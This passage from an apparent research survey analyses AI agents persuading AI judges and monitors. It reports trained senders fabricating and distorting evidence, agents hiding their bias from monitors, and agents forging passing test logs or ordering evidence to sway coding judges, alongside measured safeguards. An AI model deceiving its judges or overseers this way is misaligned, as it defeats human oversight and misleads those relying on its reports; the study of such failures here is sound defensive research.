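The ranking is reversed. A monitor that can choose permitted actions sets a floor of 0.2, which doesn't constrain an agent that always wants at least 0.3. A monitor that can set any rewards expects the agent to choose limits lower than the monitor prefers, so it rewards the agent for raising them, and the agent chooses θ + 0.4. With the menu, the monitor truthfully picks the schedule for an unbiased agent, and the actual agent sets the limit at 1.8 in 30% of cases. In the last three rows, the agent does better than it would if the monitor knew its bias, so it has a reason to appear unbiased.

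A monitor that expects this will ignore the agent's account. Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, and an unbiased monitor chooses the permitted actions. The developer loses 0.027 if the monitor diagnoses the bias accurately, and 0.045 if it believes an agent that always claims to be unbiased. If the monitor ignores the claim and sets the single best cap, the loss is 0.030, so ignoring the claim avoids most of the extra loss from believing it.

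Rewards can't restore the first best if the agent effectively chooses its own schedule. To make an agent with a bias of 0.3 choose θ, the developer has to charge it 0.6 per unit of memory. The agent could avoid this charge by claiming to be unbiased, so it would admit its bias only for a flat bonus of at least 0.39. But an unbiased agent would falsely claim to be biased for any bonus above 0.21, and would then set limits 0.3 too low. No bonus therefore makes both agents report their bias truthfully. The developer's menu avoids this conflict only because the monitor chooses from it and already knows the agent's bias.

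The single cap remains valid, because its proof already allows the agent to claim any bias. The developer still needs a source other than the agent for its estimate of the average squared bias. He et al. prove that if the developer has only an upper bound on the bias and knows nothing about the state, the best random rule for an agent at that bound is still the best worst-case rule.

The monitor's other results become usable again if it can measure the agent's bias from the agent's behaviour. In the model, an agent with full discretion always chooses θ + b, so the monitor could work out b from a single past decision once it learned the right limit, θ. Real decisions are noisier, so the monitor would need many of them, all from cases that the agent couldn't recognize as tests.

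## Measuring how language models behave as senders and judges

A developer has to estimate an agent's bias and several other quantities that the theory assumes are known. To work out what a sender can gain from a particular judge, the developer also needs to know the judge's prior, how the judge updates it, and how often the sender makes up evidence.

The prior is the easiest to measure. The developer can ask the judge how likely a change is to be sound before showing it any evidence, much as Dütting and colleagues asked models what customers would believe after reading a slogan. The developer then compares the answer with the share of past changes that were sound.

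Fabrication needs its own measurement because the persuasion and disclosure models rule it out. Suppose every sound change in the running example comes with a passing log, and the agent forges a passing log for a share f of the unsound ones. The posterior probability that a change with a passing log is sound is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7f), so the judge should accept it only if f is at most 3/7. The same limit applies to the share of unsound changes that a lax test suite passes, but the judge can read a test suite, whereas it cannot tell from a forged log how many others are forged. If the agent forges a log for every unsound change and the judge believes them all, the judge accepts everything and its payoff is −0.4.

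The developer needs tasks with a known answer, such as code changes with hidden tests, to measure the sender's gain. The developer can then compare the acceptance rate with the theoretical maximum, which is 60% in the running example. A rate clearly above 60% means the judge has the wrong prior, misreads the sender's scheme, departs from Bayes' rule or treats forged evidence as real. A lower rate doesn't rule these problems out, because the sender may be unskilled.

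### Describing how a judge updates

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe departures from Bayes' rule with several formulas from economics and psychology. The most flexible is the α-β model of the economist David Grether. With two states, it says that

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵅ × (likelihood ratio)ᵝ,

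where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the change is sound, divided by the chance of seeing it if the change is unsound. Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A judge with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with β above 1 reacts too much. A judge with α below 1 neglects the base rate.

In the running example, the agent's suite passes every sound change and a share x of the unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio after a pass is 1/x. The judge accepts a change that passes if x is at most (3/7)^(α/β). The table shows the results when the agent knows the judge's α and β and picks the laxest suite whose passes the judge still accepts.

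| Judge | α | β | Unsound changes that pass | Submissions accepted | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| Reacts too little | 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 0.17 |
| Reacts too much | 1 | 2 | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |

The judge that reacts too little behaves like a Bayesian judge with an acceptance threshold of 0.7, and the last two behave like one with a threshold of about 0.4. More generally, concavification still gives the sender's best payoff if the judge's posterior is a fixed distortion of the Bayesian one, by a theorem of Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang that Cheng and colleagues cite.

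Under-reaction protects the judge only when the agent tailors the evidence to the judge. If the developer instead requires every submission to take the earlier test, which passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of unsound ones, under-reaction hurts the judge. A Bayesian judge has a posterior of 0.66 after a pass, so it accepts and earns 0.13. The judge with β at 0.5 has a posterior of 0.48 after a pass, so it rejects everything and earns nothing.

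A developer can estimate α and β by showing the judge evidence of known strength under different priors. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight-line relationship:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio.

Ordinary regression then gives both numbers. If the points scatter widely around the line, the judge doesn't follow a rule of this kind, and the table above is a poor guide to what a sender could gain from that judge.

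### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), the most encouraging of the available studies, compares models' changes of belief with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Agreement rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.91. Every model tested updated too little, which suggests a β below 1 in Grether's terms, though the tests covered only a few model families.

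*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) likewise finds that GPT-4o and a Claude model reported posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, with small but significant deviations. In 99% of cases in another of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses, which made its likelihood ratio infinite. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100%, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's posteriors were below 95%.

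A judge can pass a test against its own likelihoods and still be easy to mislead. If it assigns a low probability to unsound changes passing the agent's tests when they often pass, it will update coherently from a false premise. The developer therefore also has to compare the judge's likelihoods with the agent's behavior.

Language models also seem to get worse at updating their beliefs in long exchanges. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that in games with hidden information, models update roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes at first, but follow it less closely and make smaller updates as the games go on. An agent that can prolong a review may therefore be able to entrench the judge's opinion before the important evidence arrives.

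Cheng and colleagues tested whether the order of evidence matters. They used trials from the published records (1674 to 1913) of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model split each trial into separate pieces of evidence, and six models acted as the court, seeing the pieces in three rounds. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other. A Bayesian court that had seen all the evidence would hold the same belief in both conditions.

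All six models departed from this pattern. They convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when instructed to use Bayes' rule. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases in one condition and 22% in the other. This gap suggests how much the opening can influence the course of a case, though it isn't a mistake in itself, because the court had seen different evidence at that point.

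Unlike the other comparisons in the study, the order test doesn't require anyone to know how strong the evidence is. Cheng and colleagues calculated Bayesian posteriors using strength ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When 35 crowdworkers reviewed 435 of the ratings, they adjusted 229, and the correlation between the original and adjusted ratings was about 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence. Some apparent errors by the judges could therefore be errors in the ratings.

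For a coding judge, the simplest remedy is to stop the agent from choosing the order, by fixing it or randomizing it for each submission. The developer can then run the judge on several orders and check whether the verdict changes.

Instructions can also change how a model updates, but not reliably. In tests that presented the strongest evidence first, Cheng and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to stay closer to its prior, and its first-round conviction rate fell from 56% to 7%. GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 98% under the same type of instruction and 94% under the Bayesian instruction. A developer who wants a stricter judge should therefore hard-code the threshold instead of asking the judge to be cautious.

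Small models mostly failed to follow the prescribed rules, so the researchers trained three of them with a reward for matching the correct posterior. This cut the average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. The trained models' beliefs were still off by 17 to 23 percentage points on average, which is more than enough to make a model accept when the correct posterior is 0.4.

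Cheng and colleagues also trained senders against these simulated judges. Senders trained on a mixture of updating rules shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only on Bayesian judges, including when they faced GPT-5 mini. A developer who uses an idealised Bayesian judge to estimate the sender's advantage will probably underestimate it.

### How much language models gain by persuasion

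*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* measures gains on a much larger set of topics. The researchers took disputed claims from four collections of arguments, including debate websites and the forum r/ChangeMyView, and used 475 of them for testing. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) before and after reading the sender's arguments for it. The sender's gain is the change in this score. The table shows the average gains.

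| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

These models are far behind current ones, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about what senders can do now. The paper defines the sender's optimal gain by concavification, but its tables give only changes in score. Nobody knows the true state of a disputed claim, which makes an exact optimum hard to calculate.

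We can still put a rough limit on a sender's average gain. Suppose a Bayesian judge picks the whole number nearest to the position it expects to be right. Its posteriors average to its prior, so its expected position can't rise on average. Rounding can shift its choice by at most half a point before the message and half a point after it, so no sender can gain more than one point on average. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27, so either the judge started out too sceptical of these claims, or it gave the arguments more weight than it would have if it had known how the sender chose them.

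Gains depended more on the judge than on the sender. Against Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points with a single message and 1.81 in three rounds. Even an untrained sender with 3 billion parameters gained 1.34 from Mistral in three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 gained from Llama. Training that small sender by reinforcement learning against Llama raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, and the improvement carried over to the other judges. A developer therefore has to measure the sender's advantage against the judge that will be used, because the advantage over one judge does little to predict the advantage over another.

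The researchers also wanted to measure how much each message reveals about the state, given everything said before. This is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the message is unrelated to the state. As a substitute, they measured how similar the messages were in meaning. Larger models' messages grew less similar over the rounds, which the paper interprets as adaptive disclosure. But a sender that invents a new story each time would also produce varied messages, so a drop in similarity doesn't show that the messages revealed anything about the state.

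### Describing a reporting rule in conversation

A real sender usually can't write its reporting rule into the judge's instructions. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the sender instead tells the judge how often to expect honesty. For example, a car seller might tell a buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller will lie when a car is bad. The buyer can then work out how much to trust a favourable description. One version of the method shows the calculation, and another conveys the same reasoning in everyday language.

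With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the sender and judges that knew their priors and payoffs, the version with calculations won acceptance in 98% of cases, the everyday version in 83%, a plain appeal in 58%, and a more rhetorical appeal in 56%. The gap narrowed when both sides had to infer the priors and payoffs from the story. The version with calculations then won acceptance in 87% of cases, the everyday version in 96%, and the two appeals in about 85%. Most of these rates come from 100 scenarios. In a check with 1,000, the rates for the calculation and everyday versions barely changed, but the plain appeal did much worse.

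The researchers then tested whether judges followed the mathematics or were merely impressed by it. The table shows acceptance rates in 100 scenarios for each type of message, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and judge.

| Calculation in the message | Judge that knows the theory | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |
| Unrelated to the decision | 75% | 47% |

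The judges evidently noticed wrong arithmetic, but they were much worse at noticing when correct arithmetic was irrelevant to their choice. The gaps of 5 and 8 points between the first and last rows could be due to chance. An agent that fills a pull request with valid but irrelevant statistics might get a similar benefit.

A larger problem is that nothing binds the sender to the scheme it describes. A coding agent could describe the 3/7 scheme and then report a pass every time. If the judge believed the description, it would accept everything. The experiments count acceptances, so a high success rate doesn't show that the sender followed its scheme.

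### What happens when training rewards only persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* how a sender changes when its reward depends on the judge's belief. They used 1,121 Old Bailey cases for training and 100 for testing. The sender played the prosecutor, was instructed to be honest, and had a fixed list of evidence that the judge couldn't see. It argued for three rounds, and the judge gave a probability of guilt after each one. The sender's reward was the judge's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

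The senders were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a larger Qwen3.5 model. A neutral judge started at a 50% probability of guilt, and a stubborn one, instructed to demand overwhelming proof, started at 10%. After 100 training steps, the average rise in the stubborn judge's belief had grown from 49 to 86 percentage points with the smaller sender and from 37 to 86 with the larger one, leaving the judge about 96% sure of guilt on average.

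Fabrication also rose with training, from about one false claim per game to more than six. The smaller model, for example, invented surveillance video from a public house, although the court's records end in 1913. The trained senders also distorted real evidence more often and told the judge what probability it should hold. A sceptical judge made things worse in one respect, because the smaller sender fabricated something in 73% of games after training against the neutral judge and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

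A Bayesian judge with the right prior would have shown no average shift, whatever the sender did. The judge was told to use a 10% prior, which may have been too low for these cases, so some of the initial shift of 0.49 could be justified. The increase during training is harder to justify, because the cases stayed the same while the arguments became less truthful. The judge's instructions said that the prosecutor might show only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true", so the judge was applying the disclosure model to a sender that could forge evidence.

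In MixTalk, where a reliable check could make the sender lose its reward for persuasion, lying brought only modest gains. Wei and colleagues set no penalty for lying. They examined 8,800 games to see which of 42 strategies were associated with higher final beliefs, after controlling for differences between cases, prompts and senders. Misrepresentation, pressure on the judge's stated belief and false information had some of the strongest associations, as did some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument. These are correlations, so they don't prove that fabricating caused the higher beliefs. They do suggest that honest persuasion also worked, and that the reward gave the sender no reason to prefer it.

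Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers showed the senders false claims from different stages of training and asked whether each was true of the case. Later versions of the senders wrongly accepted more of these claims than earlier versions did, especially when the question came in the middle of an argument. Asking a sender to confirm its own evidence therefore becomes less useful as persuasion training continues.

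### Which safeguards worked

Wei and colleagues first gave the sender definitions of all 42 strategies and told it which 11 were forbidden. They also trained some senders on honest example games before the reinforcement learning. Both measures reduced misconduct at the start, but the senders soon went back to forbidden strategies when the reward depended only on belief. In some cases, a sender correctly listed what was forbidden in its written reasoning, then used forbidden strategies in its argument anyway.

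Penalties worked better. Each type of forbidden strategy that appeared in a game reduced the reward by 0.3, while the largest possible gain from the stubborn judge was 0.9. The table shows the changes after 200 steps, with the 4-billion-parameter sender first.

| Preparation before penalty training | Forbidden strategies per game | Shift in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Down 57% and 55% | Up 27% and 26% |
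| Written guidance and honest examples from GPT-5.4 mini | Down 72% and 61% | Up 31% and 49% |

The combination in the last row gave the best trade-off, similar to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 on the same task. Honest examples from the sender's own earlier games added little. A good teacher probably helped because it showed the small models effective honest arguments that they would rarely have found on their own.

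Penalties reduced coercive strategies more than they reduced distortion and fabrication. The design of the penalty may be partly responsible, because it depends only on whether a strategy appears. A sender that has invented one fact gets no further penalty for inventing five more. A developer could instead penalize each false claim, since the same audit already counts them.

The researchers also tried teaching senders to recognise fabrications, using real, paraphrased and altered evidence as well as invented claims. The senders became nearly perfect at this, but they used almost the same number of forbidden strategies per game as senders without the training. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because better knowledge doesn't change the sender's payoff, whereas a penalty does.

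Detecting invented claims is more useful when the judge can do it. The auditing model could identify them because it had the full list of evidence, which the judge lacked. If a coding judge can check each log the agent cites against a store the agent can't edit, it can reject invented logs immediately, and the agent can only choose which genuine results to report.

### Evidence made to look credible

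*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model configurations on 4,800 false claims based on news articles. The supporting evidence was fabricated, and a language model had revised it to avoid obvious contradictions. Each model rated its belief in a claim from 1 to 5. Without the evidence, average ratings ranged from 1.2 to 2.6, depending on the model and the difficulty of the claims. With it, ratings rose by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91, and a single piece of evidence produced much of the effect.

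Qwen-Turbo was more gullible when it reasoned before answering. Its average for the subtlest claims was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to build on the premises it receives instead of checking them against its existing knowledge. The change in belief also affected advice. In a test with 800 requests, fabricated evidence altered 29% of GPT-5's recommendations.

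These judges may have updated correctly given their assumptions. Human experts rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence as credible, and a Bayesian judge that expects evidence to be genuine should change its mind when it sees some. The mistake is in the judge's assumed likelihoods, which don't account for how easily someone could have produced the same text for a false claim.

Wan and colleagues' remedy, which they call deceptive intent shielding, has a second model read the evidence first and attach a warning about the evidence's purpose. This lowered belief in the false claims by between 8.4% and 40.9%. It worked best when the second model was GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence. In that setup, GPT-5's score for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave with no evidence.

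All the claims in these tests were false, so a judge that believed none of them would have got a perfect score. The results don't show whether the warnings would also make a judge reject true claims with genuine evidence. In one check, GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but honest evidence supports its claim too. Before using such a warning, a developer should measure how it affects judgments of true claims with genuine evidence as well as false ones.

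*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests arguments for both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o (2024) initially answered 56% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 27% after three rounds of arguments for wrong answers and rose to 94% after three rounds of arguments for right ones. The arguments corrected 85% of its wrong answers and overturned 51% of its right ones. Arguments for right answers were clearly more effective, but that may not be enough for a judge that sees mostly unsound work. If 30% of the changes submitted to a coding judge were sound, and the judge accepted 94% of the sound changes and 73% of the unsound ones after hearing the agent's case, only 36% of the changes it accepted would be sound.

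### When models grade the results

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the person being persuaded, which is a weakness if the aim is to predict how people will react. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements of whether an argument changed someone's mind with what people had reported. Every model showed only slight agreement with those reports. The models gave more weight to credibility signals and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, 25 AI researchers liked the everyday version best, while model graders leaned towards the version with calculations.

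The objection matters less for an AI judge, because the developer wants to predict that judge's verdict. It still applies when a model decides what counts as a fabrication. Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen3.5 model as the judge and as the auditor that both set the penalties and counted misconduct afterwards. A sender could therefore have learned forms of misconduct that this model doesn't detect, and the final count would have missed them.

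Human annotators checked the audits of 30 games, some of them from senders trained with penalties, and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. However, the annotators were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Model size also limits what these results can show. The trained senders had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest showed the same pattern as the others. A more capable sender might find honest arguments more easily, or it might invent evidence that is harder to spot. We can't tell which from these experiments. In the dialogue experiments, small judges often accepted proposals without much reasoning, so a high success rate against them may reflect compliance more than persuasion.

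A developer who repeats Wei and colleagues' experiment with a larger sender should use one auditor to set the penalties and a different one for the final count. Human reviewers should also mark a sample of games before they see the auditors' verdicts.
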